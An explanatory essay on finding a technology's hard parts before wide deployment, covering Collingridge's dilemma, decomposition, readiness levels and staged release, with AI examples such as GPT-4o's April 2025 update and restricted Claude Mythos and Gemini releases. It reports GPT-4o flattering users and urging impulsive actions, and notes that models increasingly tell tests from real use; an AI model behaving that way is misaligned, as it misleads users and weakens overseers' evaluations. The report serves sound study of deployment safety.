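# Finding the hard parts of a powerful technology before wide deployment: decomposition, staged release and limited trials

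## What it means to find the hard parts before wide use

Scoping the difficulty of a technology means finding out, before wide deployment, which of its parts are hard, how hard they are and how they can fail. Deployment is wide when a technology has so many users, or such important uses, that its failures do serious damage and it is difficult to withdraw. Engineers and regulators have worked on this problem for decades in aviation, medicine, weapons and industrial plants, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now argue about it too.

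A developer's problem is largely deciding which facts about a product to learn before release and which to learn afterward. Some facts, such as whether a drug is poisonous at the normal dose or whether a wing holds at full load, must be learned before release because learning them from users would mean injuring users. Other facts, such as what customers will use the product for or how a million copies will affect one another, don't exist until people have it. Most of the disagreement is about a large third group of facts, which a developer could learn either before or after release, but with burdens that differ in size and fall on different people.

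### Three kinds of difficulty

"Hard" can mean several things, one of which is that a technology is difficult to make work at all. Physicists spent decades trying to get more energy out of a controlled fusion reaction than they put into it. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, first did so in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. It was still the only machine to have done so in August 2026, according to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), a post for Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The company is building a machine that it expects to be the next. This comparison counts only the energy that goes directly into the reaction, so a power station is still some way off. According to Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), no device yet combines high fusion performance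 with the duration, repeatability and supporting technology needed for practical electricity generation. Staged release doesn't help with this kind of difficulty because there is nothing to release, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

A technology that works may still be hard to make reliable for everyone who uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had run its usual tests and tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Within days staff saw the problem and began to restore the old version.

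OpenAI could probably have found the model's sycophancy before release instead of learning about it from the public. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that staff had discussed the risk for a while, but none of the tests that fed into the release decision measured it.

Another hard part is living with a technology's effects on society, which can arise even when the product does exactly what its makers intended. USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* gives the example of antibiotics, which save lives but whose overuse has bred resistant bacteria that threaten patients. A clinical trial can show that an antibiotic cures an infection and roughly how often it harms the person who takes it. But resistance depends on how much of the drug a whole population takes over many years, which a trial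 with a few hundred patients barely changes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described this last problem in general form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow".

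Collingridge's example was the motor car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is difficult.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people fail to foresee a young technology's effects because the technology is still changing and because its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Efforts to control it fail once other technologies depend on it, because changing it then means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

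Entrenchment can also distort the evidence. Electricity planners who fear shortages assume high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks correct. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle", according to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), a review of his work. Learning from use is difficult in this case because the decision to build helped produce the demand that seems to justify it.

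Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to recommend decisions that are easy and inexpensive to correct. He thought better prediction was hopeless for a truly new technology, since nobody can put probabilities on outcomes that nobody has imagined. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if a mistake comes to light quickly and at little cost, and if the damage in the meantime is small and quick to undo. In practice this favours many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, short lead times and keeping several technical options open at once. Genus and Stirling report that his case studies in inflexibility included nuclear power, the US space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and system-built tower blocks.

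A developer who chooses small units to stay correctable gives up the savings that a large, rigid plant may offer once it is running. Croy objected that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to take the most correctable path gives a developer no way to decide how much correctability to aim for. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial, and where a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be the reasonable one.

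The objection is a good one against a rule that every technology should be easy to correct, but it is less effective against a weaker rule. OpenAI could return to the previous version of GPT-4o without having foreseen what its April update would do, and the full rollback took about a day. A developer can often tell from the design alone how hard a technology will be to reverse. But judging how much that ability to reverse is worth requires some forecasting of how bad the mistakes will be, which the design does not reveal. Croy concludes only that, while knowledge is scarce, developers should pursue several alternatives and make sure that some of them are easy to correct. Croy adds that few technologies are as unknown as the car was in 1908; people could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990.

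AI policy faces a dilemma similar to Collingridge's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait may leave society exposed. Because rules can become entrenched just as technologies can, Collingridge's remedy carries over fairly easily. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies something like it to regulation, proposing that AI policies be provisional, with the means of revision and rollback built in from the start. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also counts flexible regulation as a way out, but it returns to an approach that Collingridge had ruled out, trying to predict as early as possible the different futures that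 a technology could bring.

### The basic terms

The same few terms recur in every field that has faced this problem, and one hypothetical product is enough to explain them. Suppose a firm builds a controller for household heat pumps. The device switches each pump on and off so that the home stays warm but uses most of its electricity when power is cheap.

*Decomposition* means splitting a problem into parts, judging or testing the parts separately, and then recombining them. The firm's engineers might separately test the controller's thermometer, radio link, switch, and software for forecasting how fast a house cools. The controller can still fail even if every part passes. For example, the forecasting software could need a temperature reading every minute, while the radio sends one every ten minutes to save its battery. Testing each part alone won't reveal this mismatch, because each meets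 its own specification.

A *limited trial* is any test on a smaller scale or in a narrower setting than the intended use. Pilots, beta tests and simulations all count. Suppose the firm puts controllers into 200 homes in one mild coastal town and watches them from March to May. It will learn whether installation goes smoothly and whether residents override the settings, but not how the controller performs in a very cold January. A second trial in a colder place would show that. No trial with 200 homes, however long, can show what happens when a million controllers respond to the same cheap hour and start a million pumps at once. To learn that, the firm has to simulate that many controllers or wait until they are in use.

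*Staged release* means widening access in steps, with time to observe between them. Each step can add users (5,000 homes, then 100,000), functions (the device first only advises the householder, and later works the switch itself) or strength (the device is allowed to delay heating by ten minutes at first, and later by three hours). The time between steps matters as much as their number. After its small user test, OpenAI released the April update to everyone over a Thursday and Friday, then monitored it for two days. Steps that close together would reveal almost nothing about how a heating controller works in winter.

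A *gate* is a decision point that a project may pass only if it has produced evidence specified in advance. The heating firm might commit to staying at 5,000 homes until the controller has run for a full winter without any home falling below 16°C for more than an hour. Release can also proceed in stages without gates, but the firm then decides whether the results are good enough only after seeing them, and that judgment is easier to get wrong when money depends on it. A firm can also measure a problem without gating on it. Before the April failure, OpenAI ran tests for hallucination and deception but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Afterwards, it committed to treating such problems as grounds for blocking one.

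A *reversible release* is one that the developer can withdraw or change after finding a fault. If the heating software runs on the firm's own servers, staff can restore last month's version overnight. If it sits on a chip with no connection, someone has to visit every house to change it. If the firm has published the design for anyone to copy, it cannot get the copies back. Similarly, a company can change an AI model that it hosts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, cannot be recalled.

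A release can become entrenched even while the firm is still able to restore the old software. Suppose the controllers flatten the evening peak in demand so well that the grid operator closes a standby power station. The firm can still roll back its software overnight, but the town now depends on the new version.

### Where the views part

Some would split the problem into parts and test the hardest first, as the Wright brothers did with flight and as Shankland says Commonwealth Fusion Systems did with its magnets. Others would release in stages and learn from use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends this approach for AI, arguing that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. A stricter version of staged release would widen use only when the evidence required at each stage is in. Some critics reject gradual testing because they think it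 wastes time, and others because they think it cannot show the worst failures, which may appear only once a technology is too powerful or too widespread to withdraw.

People who hold these views disagree on four questions, including whether estimates built from parts are accurate. Each change in OpenAI's April update had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that the changes caused harm in combination. If that is typical, decomposition will miss much of the difficulty.

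Another question is whether small trials predict how a technology will perform in wide use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds an "evaluation gap" in AI, meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Older fields may have this problem to a different degree, and they have had longer to work on it.

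Working in stages could slow development, because everyone waits between steps, or speed it up, because developers find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Not everyone considers slower development a drawback. OpenAI has said that it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

The last issue is responsibility for harm caused in the process. The 200 households in the heating trial agreed to take part, but their neighbours, who would also lose power if the pumps overloaded the local grid, did not. Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in such decisions, but as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify these people in advance or how they could exert influence against more powerful interests.

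## Split the problem and test the hardest part first

A product that needs all of its parts to work will fail if one of them doesn't. Suppose it needs three new parts, and its engineers estimate the chances of making them work at 95%, 90% and 10%. If those chances are independent, the product has about a 9% chance of working (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1). Finishing the two easy parts raises that only to 10%, while solving the hard one raises it to about 86%.

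The order of work also affects the cost of failing. Suppose testing each of the three parts costs $1 million, and the firm gives up at the first failure. If it tests the hardest part last, it will spend $2.8 million on average, because it will usually pay for all three tests before finding out that the hard part fails. If it starts with the hardest part, it will spend $1.2 million on average. But the firm should begin with the part that has the highest chance of failure per dollar of testing, so if testing the hard part cost $20 million, the two $1 million tests should come first. Finding a cheaper way to test the hard part therefore helps a great deal.

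### Flight in three parts

*Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, divides the difficulties of flight into building the wings, supplying the power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. Wright thought engineers had already gone a long way towards solving the first two. An 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles per hour, but it failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Once someone solved that problem, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

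Engines were also improving without the Wrights' help. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced the lecture, said that the weight of steam engines had fallen from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. Control had progressed much less. A glider balances when its centre of gravity coincides with its centre of pressure, the point at which the force of the air effectively acts on the wings. But the centre of pressure moves with every change in the wind or in the angle of the wing. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, tried to keep the two aligned by shifting his body, and made some 2,000 glides before a fall killed him in 1896. The brothers calculated that these glides totalled about five hours in the air over five years. They concluded that the problem of flight remained unsolved mainly because nobody had had enough practice.

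So they looked for a way to practise for hours at a time, cheaply and close to the ground. They planned to tie a glider to a rope in a steady wind, which would hold it up much as an engine would. Instead of shifting the pilot's weight, they steered up and down with a small movable surface in front of the wings, and kept the machine level from side to side by twisting the wings. They tested the wing-twisting on a five-foot kite in 1899. The next year, at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, they flew a full-size glider as a kite, working its controls by cords from the ground, and then glided it down a sand hill with a pilot aboard.

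The controls worked better than the brothers had hoped, but the wings produced too little lift. According to the published tables, the 1900 glider should have carried a pilot in a 21-mile-per-hour wind with its wings tilted at 3°. It needed about 20°, in a stronger wind. As a result, the brothers got about two minutes of practice instead of the hours they had planned. A much larger glider in 1901 produced barely a third of the lift they had calculated. They had expected wings to be one of the easier parts, but the lack of lift limited how much they could learn about control, which was the hard part.

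The brothers went home that summer close to giving up, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and Wilbur predicted that people would fly but not in his lifetime. Preparing the lecture made him go back over the results. The brothers then tested wings separately, measuring more than 200 miniature wing shapes in a wind tunnel at their bicycle shop. In the published lecture, Wilbur suspected several errors, including a wind gauge that read about 15% too high, a standard figure for air pressure that was at least 20% too high, and Lilienthal's lift table. The tunnel tests showed that Lilienthal's data were not at fault, according to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*. The brothers built a machine with an engine only after they had a glider they could control in every direction, in 1902. The powered machine flew in December 1903.

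Wright had picked the right part to work on first, but the wings were further from finished than he had thought. Any ranking of parts by difficulty is a forecast, and the brothers could correct theirs quickly because a glider cost little to build and rebuild.

### The monkey and the pedestal

Astro Teller (2016), in *Tackle the Monkey First*, gives similar advice to teams at X, the Alphabet division he runs to develop speculative technologies. Suppose a team has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. It should spend no time on the pedestal, because the pedestal is useless if the monkey can't learn. Teller expects some people to build it first anyway, so that they have something to show when the boss asks for an update. His rule is therefore partly a warning to managers that teams will start with the easy parts if only visible progress is rewarded.

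Teller's example is Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater. The ocean absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and holds most of it as bicarbonate. *Quitting = optimism?* (Hohne, 2021) explains that the team made seawater more acidic, which turned the bicarbonate back into carbon dioxide gas they could extract. Combining the gas with hydrogen, using heat and a catalyst, produces a liquid fuel that could replace petrol. If the hydrogen is made with renewable electricity, burning the fuel adds no new carbon to the air. Teller calls the core technology relatively straightforward to build. The doubtful part was whether anyone could sell the fuel at a competitive price.

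The team decided in advance what result would end the project. Its leader, Kathy Hannun, calls this a "kill metric" in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (2016). Fuel at $8 a gallon would have been competitive in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. Distribution, marketing and profit would take about $3 of that, so the team had to show it could produce the fuel for $5 a gallon within five years. About half of the team's work was estimating costs. A chemical engineer who had modelled oil refineries made sure the estimates included maintenance, labour, taxes and overheads, which the others might have missed.

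The team first expected a cost of $5 to $6 a gallon. After two years the estimate was closer to $15, and petrol had fallen to about $3, according to Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change*. The main problems were the costs of extracting carbon dioxide and making hydrogen. Hannun ended the project before the team had spent money on making its laboratory prototype sturdier.

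Hannun found it harder than she had expected to call a flaw fatal, because a breakthrough might always be close. That is a good reason to choose the number at the start, before anyone has two years of work to defend. But the number also reflected X's goal of having a product within five to ten years. Hannun thought the team could reach $5 in perhaps 15 to 20 years. The result ruled out sea fuel as a project for X, but someone willing to wait longer might still make it profitable, and X published the findings for anyone who wanted to try.

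The hard part can also be the science. *Worth a Shot* (Forkin, 2025) reports that X's Blixt project aimed to build a cheap, simple fusion reactor but found that the approach it was testing would not work.

### Grading the parts

Teller's rule only helps a team that can identify the hardest part of its problem. This is difficult for a warship or a space telescope, which has thousands of parts made by different companies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommends a procedure called a technology readiness assessment. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) divides it into five steps.

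An agency first writes a plan and recruits a team, usually three to five experts from outside the programme. The experts agree on what will count as evidence before they look at any.

The second step is to pick the critical technologies. These are the parts that are new, or used in a new way, and that the system needs to do its job within its budget and schedule. Managers break the product down into smaller and smaller elements and ask two sets of questions about each. The technical questions are whether the part is new or modified, whether it will have to work in a different environment from before, and whether it could interfere with the systems around it. The other questions are about consequences, such as whether the part directly affects something the system must do, and whether gaps in understanding it could upset the cost, schedule or performance. A part with a "yes" in both sets becomes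 a candidate. The outside team then confirms or changes the list and records why it left other parts off.

In the third step the team gives each critical technology a technology readiness level (TRL) from 1 to 9.

| Level | What developers have shown | Typical evidence for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | Published research |
| 2 | A concept for using them | Analysis that supports the concept |
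| 3 | The critical function works in principle | Laboratory measurements compared with predictions |
| 4 | A rough assembly works in the laboratory | Test results, with an estimate of how far they fall short of the system's goals |
| 5 | A rough assembly works in a relevant environment | Tests with supporting parts attached, in simulated conditions |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype close to the final performance, weight and volume |
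| 7 | A prototype of the system works in its operational environment | Tests in real conditions |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Results for the final design across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | The system works in actual missions | Reports from operations |

A "relevant" environment reproduces the most important and most stressful conditions the part will face. An "operational" environment is where people will actually use it. A part moves up when it performs as required in a version closer to the final product or in more realistic conditions. The team interviews the people who ran the tests, and checks how the conditions differed from real use and whether there were enough repetitions to rule out luck. It can decline to give a level if the evidence is insufficient. GAO normally wants level 7 before developers start building a technology into the system, but accepts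 level 6 for spacecraft because testing in space is impractical. If a programme grades several technologies as a group, the group gets the lowest level, since an average would hide the part most likely to make the project fail.

The last two steps are to write a report and act on it. Programme managers can attach their disagreements to the report. If a technology isn't ready, managers can switch to a proven alternative, ask users to accept less, or pay for more development. The US Navy's P-8A aircraft programme had a mature backup for each of its four critical technologies.

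Readiness levels show how much developers have proved, but not how hard the remaining work is. One part at level 4 may be a few routine tests away from level 6, while another may need a discovery that never comes. To tell them apart, managers have to ask what each part would need to reach the next level. GAO therefore also recommends a plan for every immature technology, with tasks, costs, dates and the points at which to give up on it.

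### Ten parts of a telescope

NASA applied these levels to the James Webb Space Telescope, which observes faint infrared light, so it must stay extremely cold. Decker (2008), in *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Technology Discussion For APPEL Forum*, lists ten technologies essential to the mission. They were two kinds of infrared detector, a chip to process the detectors' signals in the cold, a mechanical cooler, tiny shutters for selecting objects to study, a heat switch, the sunshield's coated membrane, a system for aligning the mirrors, the main mirror, and the structure behind it.

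Some of the ten resembled technologies that already worked in space. Coolers similar to Webb's were at level 9 for temperatures of 50 to 80 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Webb's had to reach about 6 kelvin and run for over five years, with its cold end more than 10 metres from the machinery that did the first stage of cooling. The best earlier coolers for that temperature used roughly 100 times as much power for each watt of cooling. An engineer who considered only the type of cooler might have thought Webb's was already proven.

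The mirror had no similar predecessor. Webb needed one 6.5 metres across, made of segments that could survive launch, unfold and align themselves in the cold. Nobody could make one when the project began in 1996, according to *JWST primary mirror technology development lessons learned* (2010). NASA had five companies study designs in 1999, continued with three of them, and chose beryllium in 2003. The mirror's remaining requirement for level 6 was proof that a complete segment could survive the forces of launch. Engineers tested a one-sixth section of the supporting structure at very low temperatures, and tested the alignment system on a working one-sixth-scale telescope.

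When outside experts reviewed the ten technologies in January 2007, nine had reached level 6 and the cooler had not, according to *NASA Review Board Validates New Technologies*, a statement from the main contractor, Northrop Grumman. Decker records that all ten had passed by the time the experts reported in April. NASA approved the next, more expensive phase of the project in July 2008, with launch planned for June 2013. The telescope launched in December 2021, so much work remained after every critical technology had passed.

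### When good parts fail together

One objection to decomposition is that a part may work well alone and still ruin the whole. The Wrights ran into this in 1901. To get more lift, they gave their new glider's wings the deeper curve on which Lilienthal had based his tables, but they kept the front rudder that had worked well the year before. On the first day the pilot needed the rudder's full power to avoid diving into the ground or climbing until the glider stopped, whereas a quarter of that power had given better control in 1900.

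The fault was in how the two parts combined. As a curved wing tilts closer to level, its centre of pressure moves forward, and the brothers had designed the front rudder to counteract that. But on a deeply curved wing, the centre of pressure reverses direction at small angles and moves quickly backward, so the rudder added to the movement it was meant to oppose. Two colleagues had raised this possibility while the brothers were building the glider, but Wright admits that he and his brother thought they had guarded against it.

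Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Most of those combinations are probably harmless, but grading the ten parts separately doesn't show which ones are harmful. GAO reports that practitioners worry about using grades for a few technologies to judge a system with many technologies and connections. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o seems to have gone wrong in this way.

The other half of the objection is that nobody can test a part that isn't on the list. In 2015 the US Navy left several important technologies off its list of critical ones when it assessed its $126 billion Columbia-class submarine programme. GAO concluded that Congress may not have seen the full technical risk as it committed more money. The US Army made a similar mistake with its Crusader artillery system, partly because it had worked with some of the technologies for so long. In both cases people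 knew about the parts they left off. Requiring a written reason for each omission should help with that, but it helps much less with a failure that nobody has imagined.

Even a careful list can leave out problems that belong to no single part. Webb's entry for the sunshield concerned the coated material. GAO's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope* (2006) also raised the problem of unfolding the sunshield's five layers in space, where they had to be tight enough to prevent wrinkles but not so tight that they tore. It noted too that the telescope might not fit within the rocket's limits and that the large sunshield could help make the telescope unstable.

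Supporters of decomposition reply that splitting a problem doesn't stop anyone from putting the parts back together and testing again. The Wrights found their rudder trouble by flying the complete glider, then traced its cause by taking the glider apart and flying one wing alone as a kite, which pulled upward in light winds and downward in strong ones. Control returned when they flattened the wing's curve. The readiness scale also requires some integration, since a part cannot pass level 5 without supporting parts attached or level 7 without a prototype of the system. GAO advises agencies to revisit the list whenever the design, the requirements or the intended environment changes. In 2006, researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed an additional scale for the connections between technologies, and they combine it with the ordinary levels to score the whole system. Several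 programmes have used it successfully, but it has a much shorter record than the original scale.

This is a good reply when developers can assemble the whole early and cheaply. The Wrights could fly a complete glider a few feet above the sand, change it and fly it again within days. In a large programme, a complete prototype usually arrives after designers have fixed most of the details and changes have become expensive. Grading the connections doesn't prevent omissions either, because no one can grade a connection they don't know exists.

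Sometimes nobody can test the whole system. According to GAO, no test facility in the United States was large enough to hold the complete Webb observatory in space-like conditions, so NASA planned to test it in pieces and rely on computer models for the rest. A model can show how known effects combine, but it leaves out any effect its makers didn't know to include. When effects appear only among millions of users, some of the evidence has to come from releasing the technology.

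## Release in stages and learn from use

Supporters of staged release argue that a developer can test only for faults that somebody has thought of, while users bring tasks, habits and bad intentions that nobody at the company expected. OpenAI, which calls its version of this approach *iterative deployment*, argues that no amount of research and testing can predict all the useful things people will do with a model or all the ways they will abuse it. A developer therefore has to learn some of this from real use, preferably while its models are weak enough for mistakes to be small.

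OpenAI says in its statement on safety and alignment that it once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, it made sense to practise for that moment by treating each existing model with more caution than its abilities called for. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually stronger systems, so each release is a chance to learn how to make the next one safe. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. If a developer kept everything in the laboratory until it was finished, schools, employers and legislators would face years of change at once.

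*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests catch a large share of faults before a change to a website goes live, but that others appear only under real load, with real data and real connections to other services. This is probably even more true of a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

### Three ways to stage a release

A developer can start by releasing a weaker version, or by limiting the release to a few users or a few functions. Releasing a weaker version lets anyone look for faults, including outside researchers and people with bad intentions, while limiting the harm they can do. Faults that the weak and strong versions share will turn up early. But some problems appear only in stronger versions. For example, if a language model can't write a convincing fake news story, the developer can't learn from its users what people would do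 with one that can.

If a developer gives the full product to a few users, it can see how the whole product behaves and talk to everyone who has it. How much it learns depends on who those users are. A trial with trusted partners will show how careful professionals use the product, but will reveal little about how thieves or lonely teenagers would use it. A small group is also unlikely to encounter rare faults, and it can't produce effects that require many users, such as a million heat pumps starting at once.

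The remaining option is to give everyone the product with its riskiest functions switched off. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, gives Anthropic's Claude models as an example. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which has been public since September 2026, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to another model. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted defenders and researchers can use it. Anthropic can learn from Fable's users how the model handles ordinary work and how people try to get around the safeguards, but not what the public would do without them.

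What outsiders can discover also depends on how they reach the product. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open. Each step towards openness helps outsiders find faults but makes it harder for the developer to control the risks. A model on a web page attracts a wide range of users, but researchers can do little except type questions and read answers. Through a programming interface, they can run systematic tests and sometimes retrain the model, while the developer can still track their activity. A downloadable model allows more thorough research than either, but the developer can no longer easily see how people use it.

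### A software rollout, step by step

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs thousands of services, and its engineers change them constantly. KL and colleagues describe how the company releases these changes. Engineers usually test a change first on a near-copy of the live system, which receives copies of real requests. This catches obvious defects with little effort, but the copy can't fully reproduce the live system's scale, mix of hardware or load on other services.

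The change then goes to a small number of live machines or a small region. The rollout pauses for a set period while an automatic checker collects measurements from those machines. Every service starts with standard measurements, such as processor and memory use, crashes and errors, and its owners can add others that reflect what the service is supposed to do.

It is usually better for the checker to compare the changed machines with similar unchanged machines over the same period than to compare each measurement with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 1%. Traffic rises and falls over the day and the week, so a limit tight enough to catch a fault at four in the morning might cause a false alarm at eight in the evening. An evening surge affects both groups of machines, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the change.

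If the results are acceptable, the change goes to a larger group and the checker repeats the process. If they aren't, most of Meta's systems automatically restore the previous version on the machines that received the change. Some pause the rollout instead and call an engineer. In both cases, the service's owner gets a message identifying the failed check.

Suppose a service has a million users and a new version harms 1 user in 200. A full release would harm 5,000 people. If the company first gives the new version to 1% of users, or 10,000 people, and stops the rollout there, the new version would harm about 50.

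That saving depends on noticing the 50. If 1% of users normally have some kind of error, about 100 of the 10,000 would have one anyway. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about 10, so 150 errors would stand out. But if 10% normally have an error, the company expects about 1,000, and chance moves that by about 30. An extra 50 could easily be luck. The company would then need a larger group or a more specific measurement, such as the number of failed payments instead of errors of every kind. (Rarer faults are harder still, because a small group may not contain a single case.)

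The checks can also go wrong. Meta's engineers stopped investigating alarms when most of them were false, and every false alarm delayed the changes waiting behind it. Loosening the limits would have let real faults through, so the company began recording whether each alarm was right and let engineers test a revised check on 30 days of past data before using it. In a year the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the company's figure was only about half a percentage point too low. But a check can stop working when the service changes, so somebody has to keep maintaining it.

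### What happens without the steps

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals on several continents, as KL and colleagues recount. The update was a small file that specified which kinds of attack CrowdStrike's software should detect. By CrowdStrike's account, the company released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent files of this kind to all customers at once. It relied on an automatic checker to catch mistakes, but the checker had a bug.

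A security company has a reason to hurry, since customers are exposed to a new attack until the update arrives. But computers began crashing almost as soon as they received the file, so waiting even an hour after sending it to the first 1% would probably have exposed the fault. If the same share of those computers had crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too.

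The harm a trial does isn't always proportional to its size, though. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Meta in which engineers replay recorded requests through a new version of one service while it stays connected to other live services. In one case, a change to the service that ranks recommendations sent badly formed data to a shared prediction service, and the machines that received it stopped working until somebody restarted them. A test that sends one such request to each of 1,000 machines can disable all of them, even if those requests are a tiny fraction of the day's traffic.

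Meta's engineers now send some test traffic to separate copies of the shared services. Over 90 days, programs on these copies crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the programs serving users. When a copy would be too expensive, they confine the test to a few live machines. Anyone planning a small first stage should therefore ask how much of the wider system it can reach, as well as how many people will use it.

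### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI brought staged release to language models in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Solaiman records that OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months while it studied the potential harms with outside partners. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

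The intervals between GPT-2 releases gave researchers time to compare the model sizes. In Cornell University surveys, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the next size down and 6.1 for the one below that. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more willing to release the full model. Other OpenAI partners showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by the last release.

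This was a good use of a weaker version. The researchers measured how one risk grew with the model's size, and OpenAI used the trend when deciding on the next step. It is less clear that the delay prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be of much use to propagandists. OpenAI also lost control of the timetable in August, when two recent graduates published their own model of about the same size, three months before the company released the original.

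According to Solaiman, developers closed or limited access to language models more often after GPT-2. For hosted models, staged release usually came to mean giving a few users access first instead of releasing a smaller version first.

### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The company said it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected other models to have similar abilities soon.

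Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers found them, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

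The model was evidently good at finding flaws, but repairs were much slower. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined the public record of flaws that Anthropic had reported. In early November the record listed 37,966 findings, with only 217 labelled "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. Some of the reports were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security vulnerabilities.

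These figures, including the 217 fixes, probably understate what the project achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly repairs it, the repair won't appear there. Even so, the backlog in open-source software looks serious.

Testing inside Anthropic could have shown how many flaws the model finds, but not how quickly hundreds of outside projects would check and repair them. The restricted release showed that, in open-source software at least, repairing flaws was harder than finding them. One argument for gradual release is that it gives society time to adapt. If defenders need that time to repair their software, the length of each stage should depend on how fast they can do it.

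Later versions remained restricted. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, became unavailable for a while, and returned for some US organisations after the government approved it. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, also went only to vetted organisations.

Google moved faster with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it gave the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and offered the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Schenck's (2026) *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* explains that Google planned to gather the testers' feedback first and widen access once it was convinced the model was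 robust enough.

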